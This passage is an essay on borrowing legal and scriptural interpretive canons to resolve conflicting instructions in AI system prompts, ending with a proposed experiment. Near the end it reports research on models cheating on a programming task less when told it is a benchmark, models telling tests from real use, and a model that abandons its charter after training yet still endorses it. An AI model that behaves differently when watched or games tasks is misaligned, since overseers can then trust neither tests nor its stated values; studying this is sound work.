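He and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting method does not guarantee a match with what a rule's writer intended. Their interpretive strategies don't guarantee one either, since the experiment could not check whether the panel's answers were right. Nobody had recorded what Anthropic would have said about each of the 5,000 conversations.

Martínez's study is more plausibly a measure of correctness, but only if a law means what most readers think it means. A purposivist could accept all its figures and still side with the judge against the majority. The argument for counting readers is weaker still for a system prompt. The public has to live under a statute and so needs to understand it, whereas the travel company wrote its prompt for one model and may have had something particular in mind.

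Suppose five models read the company's prompt and all give the French customer her refund terms in English, because the English line comes first. The entropy is zero, but the company's instruction about refunds has had no effect. If one model then follows the refund line, the entropy rises to 0.72, even though the panel has improved. Training the models to minimise disagreement would teach that model to go back to English.

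A developer may also have good reasons to leave a rule open. Legislators often use broad words because they can't foresee every case, and "demonstrate caution" covers dangers that a more precise rule would miss. He and colleagues accept that ambiguity can be worth keeping, but argue that it is riskier for AI models, which have no courts to correct a bad reading.

Disagreement is more useful as a warning. If five models split three to two over the airport bus, the company has learned with little effort that its ban needs a few more words. It can't learn from the models which words to add, because that depends on whether it minds its customers hearing about the bus.

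## Is a prompt enough like a statute or a scripture?

It depends on the rule of interpretation, because different rules rest on different assumptions about the author. The presumption that every word adds something is justified only if the author weighed every word. The specificity rule requires only that whoever wrote the narrower line wanted it to make some difference, which is as true of a tired employee adding a line about refunds as it is of Congress.

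The answer also depends on the kind of text. A customer's hurried message, the travel company's four lines and a developer's constitution all tell a model what to do, but people write them in very different ways.

### Three texts and four questions

| | Chat message | System prompt | Developer's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the author choose every word? | Rarely | In some lines, while others come from templates or old drafts | Mostly, though a long document has loose phrases |
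| Is it consistent? | Often not, because people change their minds as they type | Not reliably, as Claude Code's prompt showed | The developer aims for consistency but expects unclear passages |
| Can the model ask the author? | Yes, at once | Seldom during a conversation | No |
| Who corrects a misreading? | The user, if she notices | The company, if it reads the conversations | The developer, through tests, training and new editions |

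These are typical cases. A lawyer may write a chat message with great care, and a small firm may copy its whole system prompt from a website.

A chat message is most like ordinary speech. Śabara let people go beyond the words in ordinary speech, so he presumably would not have applied his strict rules to a customer's message.

The later-in-time rule does suit a chat message. If the customer types "a morning flight, actually afternoon is better", she has corrected herself, and her later words state her newer wish. But a line's position in the company's prompt doesn't show when it was written. Courts know when a legislature passed each section of a law, whereas the model receives the prompt as a single undated page.

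In other respects the system prompt is much like a statute. Its writers drafted it for cases they had not yet met, several people may have changed it since, and none of them is present when the model applies it. But the travel company's customers never see its prompt, so the company can use trade jargon. If it tells the model to "offer open-jaw tickets", it means tickets out to one city and home from another, which no reader could work out from the everyday meaning of "jaw".

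The argument for ordinary meaning is stronger for a published constitution, because users and journalists will judge the model by it. Anthropic has told its models to consider its intentions where its constitution is unclear. This settles, for that document, a question that textualists and purposivists still dispute about statutes.

### Precedents and training data

Some legal scholars think that models resemble judges, even if the texts they interpret differ. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judging has the same structure as alignment, the effort to make AI models act on human values. A judge extends patterns in past decisions to a new case, much as a model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt, and Caputo compares the model's answer to a court's holding. When past decisions support several answers equally well, the judge has to consider justice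 or policy. Developers give models principles for a similar reason, so that a model will withhold a recipe for anthrax even if the recipe is the most likely continuation of the text.

The comparison is weakest where it equates precedent with training data. A precedent binds a judge because a court with authority decided it. The judge also has to name the cases she follows, so the losing side can argue that they differ from its own. Training data includes novels, advertisements and quarrels on internet forums, and nobody gave these any authority. Even the developer usually can't tell which passages led to a particular answer.

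Caputo's argument also supports some legal methods more than others. He draws on Ronald Dworkin, who wanted judges to look for the principles that best justify the law as a whole, and on Cass Sunstein's account of how judges reason by analogy from one case to another. Neither theory gives canons a central place. If Caputo is right, a company might do better to give its model a dozen decided examples than a rule about lists.

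Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) do include canons in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. Their survey describes three ways AI could draw on law: models could comply with legal rules, use legal methods of interpretation, or work within legal structures developed for human relationships. They concede that law is often ambiguous and contested, but argue that any set of rules in ordinary language has this problem and that lawyers have at least found partial solutions.

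Their example of the second approach is a model whose system prompt includes the phrase "respect privacy". A user asks it to use public information to identify the people behind some anonymous social media accounts. Kolt and colleagues would have the model examine similar past cases and consider the phrase's purpose.

This example hardly needs a legal method, since unmasking strangers is an obvious breach of privacy. But if the user is being harassed and wants to know whether two anonymous accounts belong to the same person, the phrase could protect the harasser's privacy or the user's. Past cases and evidence of purpose would help the model decide, but a two-word instruction comes with neither.

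### Lotuses and bullock carts

Mīmāṃsā offers historical evidence for transfer, because Hindu jurists long ago extended its maxims from their original text to the Smṛtis. These law codes, which tradition ascribes to sages such as Manu, sometimes conflict. One of Manu's rules requires anyone who assaults a Brahman to perform a penance. The context might suggest that the rule concerns only the new- and full-moon sacrifices. According to Keith, the jurist Raghunandana used the principle that syntactic connection outranks context to read it as an independent rule that applies everywhere.

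In 1905, K. L. Sarkar collected such uses in lectures on Hindu law and compared the maxims with those of modern European law. A century later, Markandey Katju, a judge of India's Supreme Court, used the published lectures to try to revive the maxims.

Katju (2006), in *M/S. Ispat Industries Ltd vs Commissioner Of Customs, Mumbai*, decided how much duty an importer owed on iron ore. The water was too shallow for the ship to reach the jetty, so barges carried the ore the rest of the way. Customs officials used a valuation rule to add the cost of the barges to the taxable value. Katju held that the rule had to serve the act it was made under, which taxed goods at their ordinary price in international trade. The importer had already paid for transport as far as the jetty, so the officials could not add the cost of the barges.

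He supported this with the maxim that an accessory must give way to the principal thing it serves. In his ritual example, the text prescribes a post of khadira wood for tying up the sacrificial animal. If the animal is restless and the post is too weak, the priest may use a stronger wood, because the post serves the ceremony.

The second case, the Supreme Court of India's *U.P. State Agro Industrial Corporation Ltd. v. Kisan Upbhokta Parishad & Ors* (2007), was about a government order on farm equipment. Katju asked whether a bullock cart is an "agricultural implement". If it was, sugar-cane growers who wanted a subsidy had to buy their carts from a state corporation. He cited the maxim that popular meaning overrides etymology. The Sanskrit word *paṅkaja* literally means "born in mud", which would fit a worm, but people use it for the lotus. He reasoned that people likewise call a plough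 an implement but don't call a cart one.

Katju could have reached the same result in both judgments without the maxim. He had already argued in the customs case that a rule yields to the act that authorises it, and in the cart case that words normally have their everyday meaning. No one in the cart case had relied on the etymology of "implement" either. The judgments are evidence that a modern court can apply the maxims sensibly, but not that the maxims lead to better readings.

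They are also unusual. Van Berkel and colleagues describe the maxims as still in use in Indian jurisprudence, but Katju complained in 2007 that the courts had hardly used them. The only judges he could name who had used them were himself and John Edge, a chief justice at Allahabad in the 1890s. He repeated the complaint in an order with Justice A.K. Ganguly, and The Hindu reported the order as a call for "liberal use" of the maxims.

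### Which maxims can leave the Veda?

In her blog post *Hermeneutic principles in Mīmāṃsā*, Freschi presented her list as rules for interpreting the Brāhmaṇas that one could not automatically extend to other texts. A reader, Andrew, disagreed in the comments. He argued that most of the rules describe how sentences work in general, and that this generality made Mīmāṃsā's interpretations authoritative.

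Freschi answered by sorting the maxims. Some are purely logical, such as the principle that the same thing can't serve both a purpose and its opposite. Some describe features of Sanskrit. Others concern the Vedas and would suit only similar texts, such as a body of laws. A few are so specific that she could not imagine using them anywhere else.

Her sorting is more useful than a single verdict on the whole school. The half-hen maxim, that two acts which exclude each other can't both be duties under the same condition, is a matter of logic and holds for any set of instructions. Śabara's argument about the Niṣāda chief depends on how Sanskrit compounds work, and gives the wrong reading of "child psychologist". The rule that a command requires only one thing suits the Vedas but not prompts, because people who write prompts routinely put several commands into one sentence, as in "Apologise for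 the delay, offer a voucher and don't mention the strike."

The rabbinic rules pose a different problem if, as van Berkel and colleagues argue, they depend on a rabbi to apply them. A model might have some of a rabbi's learning, since its training data probably includes the Talmud and many commentaries. But a model that reads a prompt alone lacks two restraints that a rabbi faced. His colleagues could outvote him, and he could use some of the rules only if his teachers had handed down the result.

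### Appeal and precedent

Courts have more formal restraints, and one of Edge's cases shows how much they matter. Madho Singh had adopted his mother's sister's son. Relatives who would otherwise have inherited argued that Hindu law forbade the adoption, citing an old text that excluded such boys. Edge relied on a rule he attributed to Jaimini, that a sacred text is a command unless it gives a reason, in which case it is only a recommendation. The surviving quotation gave no reason, but Edge doubted that it was genuine. He also thought that if it came from a longer passage that did give a reason, it was only advice. Four of the six judges at Allahabad, including Edge, found no law against the adoption.

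The relatives appealed to London and won. In the Privy Council's *Bhagwan Singh v. Bhagwan Singh, minor*, Lord Hobhouse accepted that Edge's argument would have deserved careful thought if the question had been new. But courts all over India had held such adoptions invalid for most of the century, and he considered the matter closed. The Privy Council had just treated similar texts against adopting an only son as mere advice, and the main difference was that earlier decisions on that question had gone a different way.

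Edge's rule would be a poor one for prompts. If the travel company wrote "Don't quote fares from memory, because they change hourly" and "End every message with a smiley", the rule would make the first line optional and the second binding. It would be even worse for a constitution like Anthropic's, where most of the instructions come with explanations. Somebody could appeal against the rule in Edge's court, but the travel company couldn't appeal because it would never hear how its prompt had been read.

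A court also hears both sides before choosing between two readings, but when a customer argues to a model that "other providers" can't include the airport bus, nobody in the conversation speaks for the company. The model's reading usually doesn't carry over to later conversations either, so the next customer may get a different one. A fairly rough canon can still work well in a system where lawyers attack it, higher courts correct it and earlier decisions fill in its details.

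Companies could build some of this themselves. They could record how the model should have handled each disputed case and show it the relevant records later. Kolt and colleagues mention researchers who are already collecting decisions for this purpose. They also suggest that institutions could require AI systems to justify how they interpret safety-related instructions. Those justifications would at least give the company something to review.

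The law's legitimacy would be harder to reproduce. Kolt and colleagues regard it as law's main advantage, since people in a democracy can help make the law and hold lawmakers to account. Companies write model specs with little public involvement. This difference matters less for the linguistic canons, because "airlines, hotels and other providers" means much the same whoever wrote it.

One reason for judges to keep to an awkward text is that it may record a compromise between elected members. That reason is weaker for the travel company's prompt, which nobody voted on, so the model has less reason to preserve a clumsy phrase that defeats the line's evident purpose. The rule of lenity doesn't carry over directly either, because it protects people from punishment by the state. Contract law has a closer equivalent, which lets courts read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. A model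 could likewise give the customer the benefit of the doubt when a line about her refund is unclear.

### A letter to Mauritius

The law of agency covers people who carry out jobs for others, which is closer to what the travel company's model does than judging is. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarised this law in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Under section 2.02, if an agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the circumstances the agent knows about and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal. The test applies when the agent decides how to act, which may be long after the principal gave the instruction.

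Kolt and colleagues discuss agency law as a structure for limiting an AI system's authority and for deciding when it must ask for clarification. But section 2.02 is also a rule for reading, and it can give a different answer from the canons. (The law does not currently treat AI systems as agents, so a developer would be borrowing the standard by analogy.)

Under the omitted-case canon, the company's line "Book the cheapest flight" leaves the customer with three stopovers to save eleven euros. The absurdity doctrine probably wouldn't help her, because changing planes three times is unpleasant but hardly absurd. A reasonable travel agent would assume that the company wants its customers to come back, and would offer the direct flight while mentioning the cheaper one. But if the agent knew that the company advertised "the lowest fare or your money back", the same line would mean the lowest fare.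 If the prompt never mentioned the advertisement, the canons would produce the same reading in both cases.

Agency law also covers instructions that remain ambiguous. In 1864 a Liverpool merchant wrote to his agents in Mauritius for 500 tons of sugar, give or take fifty. They could find only about 400 tons within his price, and shipped that. They had understood that they could send the order in parts, but he had wanted it all in one ship and refused the sugar. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), the House of Lords sided with the agents. If an order can reasonably be read in two ways and the agent honestly acts on one of them, the principal can't reject the result because he intended the other.

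An English court qualified this in 1983, saying that an agent who can see that an instruction is ambiguous, and has time to ask about it, may be unreasonable to act on a guess. The model can ask the customer which day she wants to fly, so it should. With the company's instructions, it is closer to the agents in Mauritius and has to act on a fair reading. If the company dislikes the result of a fair reading, it should blame its own drafting.

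Agency law works less well when the model serves two principals. The customer may want the lowest fare while the company would like to sell her a more expensive one, and how a reasonable agent reads an instruction depends on which of them he represents. An instruction hierarchy has to specify whom the model represents before agency law can help interpret the instruction.

The standard also relies on the circumstances, which the model often learns from someone with an interest in the outcome. Suppose the company's prompt or the developer's constitution forbids the model to share one traveller's booking with another person. A woman writes that her husband has fallen ill on his trip and that she needs the name of his hotel. A reasonable clerk might tell her, but could telephone the husband first. The model has only her word that she is his wife, and he may have left to get away from her. Here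 the canon against adding exceptions fits better, because it protects someone who isn't in the conversation and thousands of copies of the model can apply it without deciding whose story to believe.

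## How could a borrowed rule be tested on a model?

Suppose the travel company adds a sentence to its system prompt: "If two instructions conflict, follow the more specific one." More French customers then get their refund terms in French. The specificity rule may not be the cause, because any sentence about conflicts might have made the model read its prompt more carefully. The model might also now be following specific instructions where it shouldn't, for example by answering questions about luggage in French too.

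It helps to separate four questions, since a rule can do well on one and badly on another.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the model already read this way? | Its replies with no rule in the prompt, as the order and source of the instructions vary |
| Can it apply the rule when told to? | Whether its replies shift with the rule, and shift the other way with the opposite rule |
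| Does the rule bring its reading closer to what the author meant? | A record of the author's intention, made before the model replied |
| Does the gain survive training and new settings? | Results after further training, and on kinds of prompt and conflict that the training left out |

Researchers already write some rules of this kind into prompts. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI evaluator. The prompt's rules about rank and later instructions are much like OpenAI's, but it has no specificity rule.

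The author's meaning is the hardest thing to measure. He et al. measured only whether models agreed with each other. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) comes closer by separating how much of the variation in a model's replies comes from what users want and how much comes from how they phrase it. The replies should stay the same if the travel company only rewords its English line, but should change if the company changes its mind about refunds.

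### A proposal for the specificity rule

The following experiment is a proposal. It would test whether the specificity rule helps a model follow instructions as their authors meant them.

Professional system prompt writers would invent firms, each with a head office and a branch. For each firm, they would write a broad instruction, a narrower one that falls entirely within the scope of the first, and a customer's message. The two instructions would require outputs that code can tell apart, such as French or English, or fares with or without tax. In half of the scenarios, the broad instruction would ask for English and the narrow one for French. The other half would reverse this, so that a model's general preference for English could not affect the result.

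The prompt would open with a line stating that head office outranks the branch. Both offices' instructions would go in the same message, because the order of a company's and a user's real messages is hard to vary. Laddha and colleagues found, for example, that the chat format of the Qwen 3.5 models rejects a system message that doesn't come first.

Each scenario would have six versions. The table shows which line a model would follow in each version if it had one simple habit.

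| Who wrote the lines | Which comes first | Follows the first line | Follows the last line | Follows rank, then the narrower line | Always follows the narrower line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same office | Narrow | Narrow | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |
| The same office | Broad | Broad | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Head office wrote the narrow line | Narrow | Narrow | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |
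| Head office wrote the narrow line | Broad | Broad | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Head office wrote the broad line | Narrow | Narrow | Broad | Broad | Narrow |
| Head office wrote the broad line | Broad | Broad | Narrow | Broad | Narrow |

Each habit produces a different column, so the replies would show which habit a model is closest to. Experiments on how people read rules work the same way. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes one in which the owner of a flat bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in dirty boots breaks the rule on any reading. Only people's judgments about a visitor in brand-new shoes, or one with muddy bare feet, show whether they follow the rule's words or its purpose.

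The table shows what each habit predicts, which may not be what the prompt's author wants. Some head offices, for example, would gladly let a branch make exceptions. Each author would therefore write down what the model should do in every version before any model replied, without knowing which rule the experiment was about. Two other people would read the same prompt and guess the author's answer. If neither guessed correctly, it would be unfair to expect a model to do so.

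Some scenarios should call for the broad line. The customer might ask about luggage when the narrow line covers only refunds, or the broad line might say "including refund questions". Without such cases, a model that always followed the narrower line would get a perfect score.

### Four prompts

Each model would see the scenarios under four conditions:

- no rule
- "If two instructions from the same office conflict, follow the more specific one."
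- the same sentence with "general" in place of "specific"
- a sentence of equal length about something irrelevant, such as the layout of the reply

If the model follows the narrower line more often when given the rule and less often when given its opposite, it can apply what it reads. If the rule and its opposite improve its answers equally, the improvement probably doesn't come from what they say.

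The irrelevant sentence is a control, because extra text can change a model's behaviour whatever its content. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) argues that without such a control, researchers cannot separate the effect of a prompt's length from that of its content. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), the control was a reminder to give a clear, properly formatted choice. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small programming models, counted 12 successes with a placebo prompt, stripped of its useful content, and 10 with the real one, though these numbers are too small to establish a difference.

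A fifth condition would be worth adding, in which the model is given only a warning that instructions may conflict and that it must resolve the conflict. He and colleagues never tested their own, similar warning by itself.

### Scoring the replies

Researchers would write a program to score each reply before seeing any replies. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a set of training tasks on ranked instructions, follows this order. Its designers first wrote the high-ranking instruction and the program that checks it, so that the check would stay valid whatever the lower-ranking messages contained.

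The program would need more categories than "right" and "wrong." A model might give the refund terms in both languages, as Reish Lakish would have advised. It might also label each answer with the reading it assumes, which *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes as an alternative to asking a clarifying question. The program would record these replies separately, along with those that follow neither approach.

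The researchers would also need to count clarifying questions separately. If a rule raised the share of correct answers but made the model ask twice as many customers for clarification, the company might prefer not to use it. The researchers could make these questions easy to count by giving the model a special tool for asking them.

The model should also receive each instruction without the one that conflicts with it. If it can't write refund terms in French even then, the cause is its French rather than how it resolves conflicts. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) corrects for such failures by dividing a model's accuracy on tasks with conflicts by its accuracy on tasks without them. A model that scored 63% with conflicts and 90% without would get 0.7.

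### How many scenarios?

Suppose the model matches the author's intention in 70% of scenarios with the irrelevant sentence and 80% with the rule. A small experiment could easily miss that difference or produce one by luck. By the usual standard, an experiment should report an effect only 5% of the time when there is none (the 5% level), and should detect a real effect of the expected size 80% of the time (80% power). The number of scenarios in each condition is then

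n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct replies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.8, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Four conditions would therefore need about 1,160 scenarios. To detect a rise from 70% to only 75%, each condition would need about 1,250.

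Using the same scenarios in every condition may reduce the number of scenarios needed. If the rule corrected 15% of the replies and spoiled 5%, about 155 scenarios would be enough. If it corrected 25% and spoiled 15%, the net gain would still be 10 percentage points, but the experiment would need about 310 scenarios.

The scenarios have to be independent. Ten replies to one scenario, or to ten scenarios that differ only in the firm's name, provide much less information than replies to ten independent scenarios. Laddha and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole scenarios when they calculated their margins of error. In the proposed experiment, the main comparison would count each scenario once, using the version where the same office wrote both lines, because the specificity rule is meant for that case. The order of the lines would be chosen at random. The other versions would show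 whether the model wrongly applies the rule to lines of different rank.

### Better readings or a stronger lean?

A rule can improve a model's score by biasing it toward one response. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, examined this problem in models that must refuse harmful requests. They gave 13 models system prompts with one of eight priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests or clarifying ambiguous ones. Each prompt came in three levels of detail. The vaguest named a priority, the next added conditions for applying it, and the most detailed also specified what to do in case of doubt.

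A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It uses the share of harmful requests that the model refuses (H) and the share of safe requests that it refuses (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate harmful requests from safe ones better, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

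Average c fell from 0.506 with the vaguest prompt to 0.363 with the most detailed one, while average d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with these average values would refuse 75% of harmful requests under the vague prompt and 80% under the detailed one. It would also refuse more safe requests, 5.8% instead of 4.6%, but someone who tested only harmful requests would miss that increase and call the change an improvement.

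The choice of priority affected d′ a little. It averaged 2.46 with prompts that favoured answering directly and 2.25 with those that asked for evidence. The results are less certain for the strongest models, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 of the requests. The labels were also imperfect. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the replies without seeing the requests, and a person who checked 105 of the final labels agreed with 72.

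The same method would suit the specificity rule. H would be the share of cases in which the model follows the narrow line when the author wanted that, and F the share in which it does so when the author wanted the broad line. If the rule raises H from 70% to 80% and F from 10% to 17%, d′ stays at about 1.8, so the model is no better at telling an exception from an ordinary case. More French customers get their refund terms in French, but more of them also get luggage advice in French. The company might accept this if it minded failing to give refund terms in French much more than giving luggage advice in French, but it could have got the same result by telling the model to use French more often.

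### Vouchers, repeated and plural

To see which tradition a model's reading resembles, a tester could give it an instruction that the traditions would interpret differently. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Send the customer a voucher" twice, and a program counts the vouchers the model sends. A Mīmāṃsā author would send two, while Rabbi Ishmael could take the repetition as emphasis and send one. Some Muslim jurists would send two unless the situation pointed to emphasis.

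The two sentences should appear side by side in some prompts and in separate sections in others. In some cases the author should want the action done twice. Someone who orders "a coffee, a coffee and a tea" expects three cups, and a model that ignored every repetition would count two. If most authors in the experiment meant emphasis, the Mīmāṃsā rule would make a model's readings worse even if the model applied it perfectly.

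The traditions divide differently over a plural without a number. If the instruction is "When a flight is cancelled, send the customer meal vouchers", the customer gets three under the partridge maxim. Most Muslim jurists also started the plural at three, since Arabic, like Sanskrit, has a separate form for two. The rabbis commonly took a bare plural to mean at least two. Under the US Dictionary Act, plural words in a federal law include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise, so one voucher might be enough.

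English has no separate form for two, so a reader who borrowed the partridge maxim's reasoning, which is to stop at the smallest number the plural allows, would send two vouchers, while one who borrowed only its number would send three. The prompt should not mention how many people are travelling or how long they will wait, because either detail could settle the number. The prompt writers would again record how many vouchers they wanted, and some may find that they had never decided.

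### Familiar cases and suspected tests

Old examples make poor test material because a model has probably read about Yates's fish and the rector of Holy Trinity, and may remember how the courts decided. Scenarios about invented firms reduce this risk, especially if researchers write them after the model's training has ended and don't publish them before the test.

Models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would score the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time.

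Models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, though perhaps not all do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a programming task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed.

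A model that suspects a test might point out conflicts it would normally leave unmentioned, even though it has little to gain by hiding how it reads a line about refunds. Researchers could add peralice's line to half of the prompts and see whether the results differ. They could also ask the model afterwards whether each conversation looked like a test, and check whether the rule still helps in the ones that didn't.

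### When the graders make the same mistake

Code can't score every instruction. To decide whether a reply "discusses" an airline, someone has to read it, and researchers often give this work to a panel of AI evaluators. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that such panels provide less evidence than they seem to. If n evaluators have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

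n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The main panel had ten evaluators and a correlation of 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5. Evaluators built on GPT, Claude and Grok models were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the researchers had counted every vote as independent.

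AI evaluators that share a model's habits are a particular danger in a test of interpretation. If they tend to follow whichever line comes first, they will mark French refund terms as a mistake and praise a model that does the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect in ordinary question answering, where evaluators gave credit for wrong answers that matched their own. Changing the kind of evaluator may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds erred in the same places, possibly because both read too literally. Researchers who need AI evaluators should compare the evaluators' verdicts with the test authors' verdicts on a sample of replies, and count scenarios instead of votes.

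### After training

If the rule works in a prompt, a developer might train it into the model so that companies don't each have to include it. The developer would then need to test the model on material unlike its training examples. For example, a model trained on travel and hotel prompts could face prompts for programming or a clinic. Researchers used a similar design in the study of goal-goal conflicts, training two models on instructions with conflicting goals and testing them on four benchmarks with other kinds of conflict.

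Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, give reasons to expect difficulties. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes under a charter with seven clauses, so that nothing in its earlier training could help it. They trained models on many documents about the charter, then on examples of five of the clauses in use. The models learned those five. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the other two clauses in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a version not trained on the documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

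A handbook of canons might therefore be weak training material unless it includes decided cases. Mīmāṃsā texts may have an advantage because their maxims come with worked cases.

In another test, every training example was consistent with both the charter and a policy of maximising profit. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, and the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still answered questions about the charter's clauses correctly and endorsed them about as often as before. Asking a model to state the specificity rule therefore can't show whether the model still follows it, so a developer would have to rerun the conflict scenarios after each later round of training.
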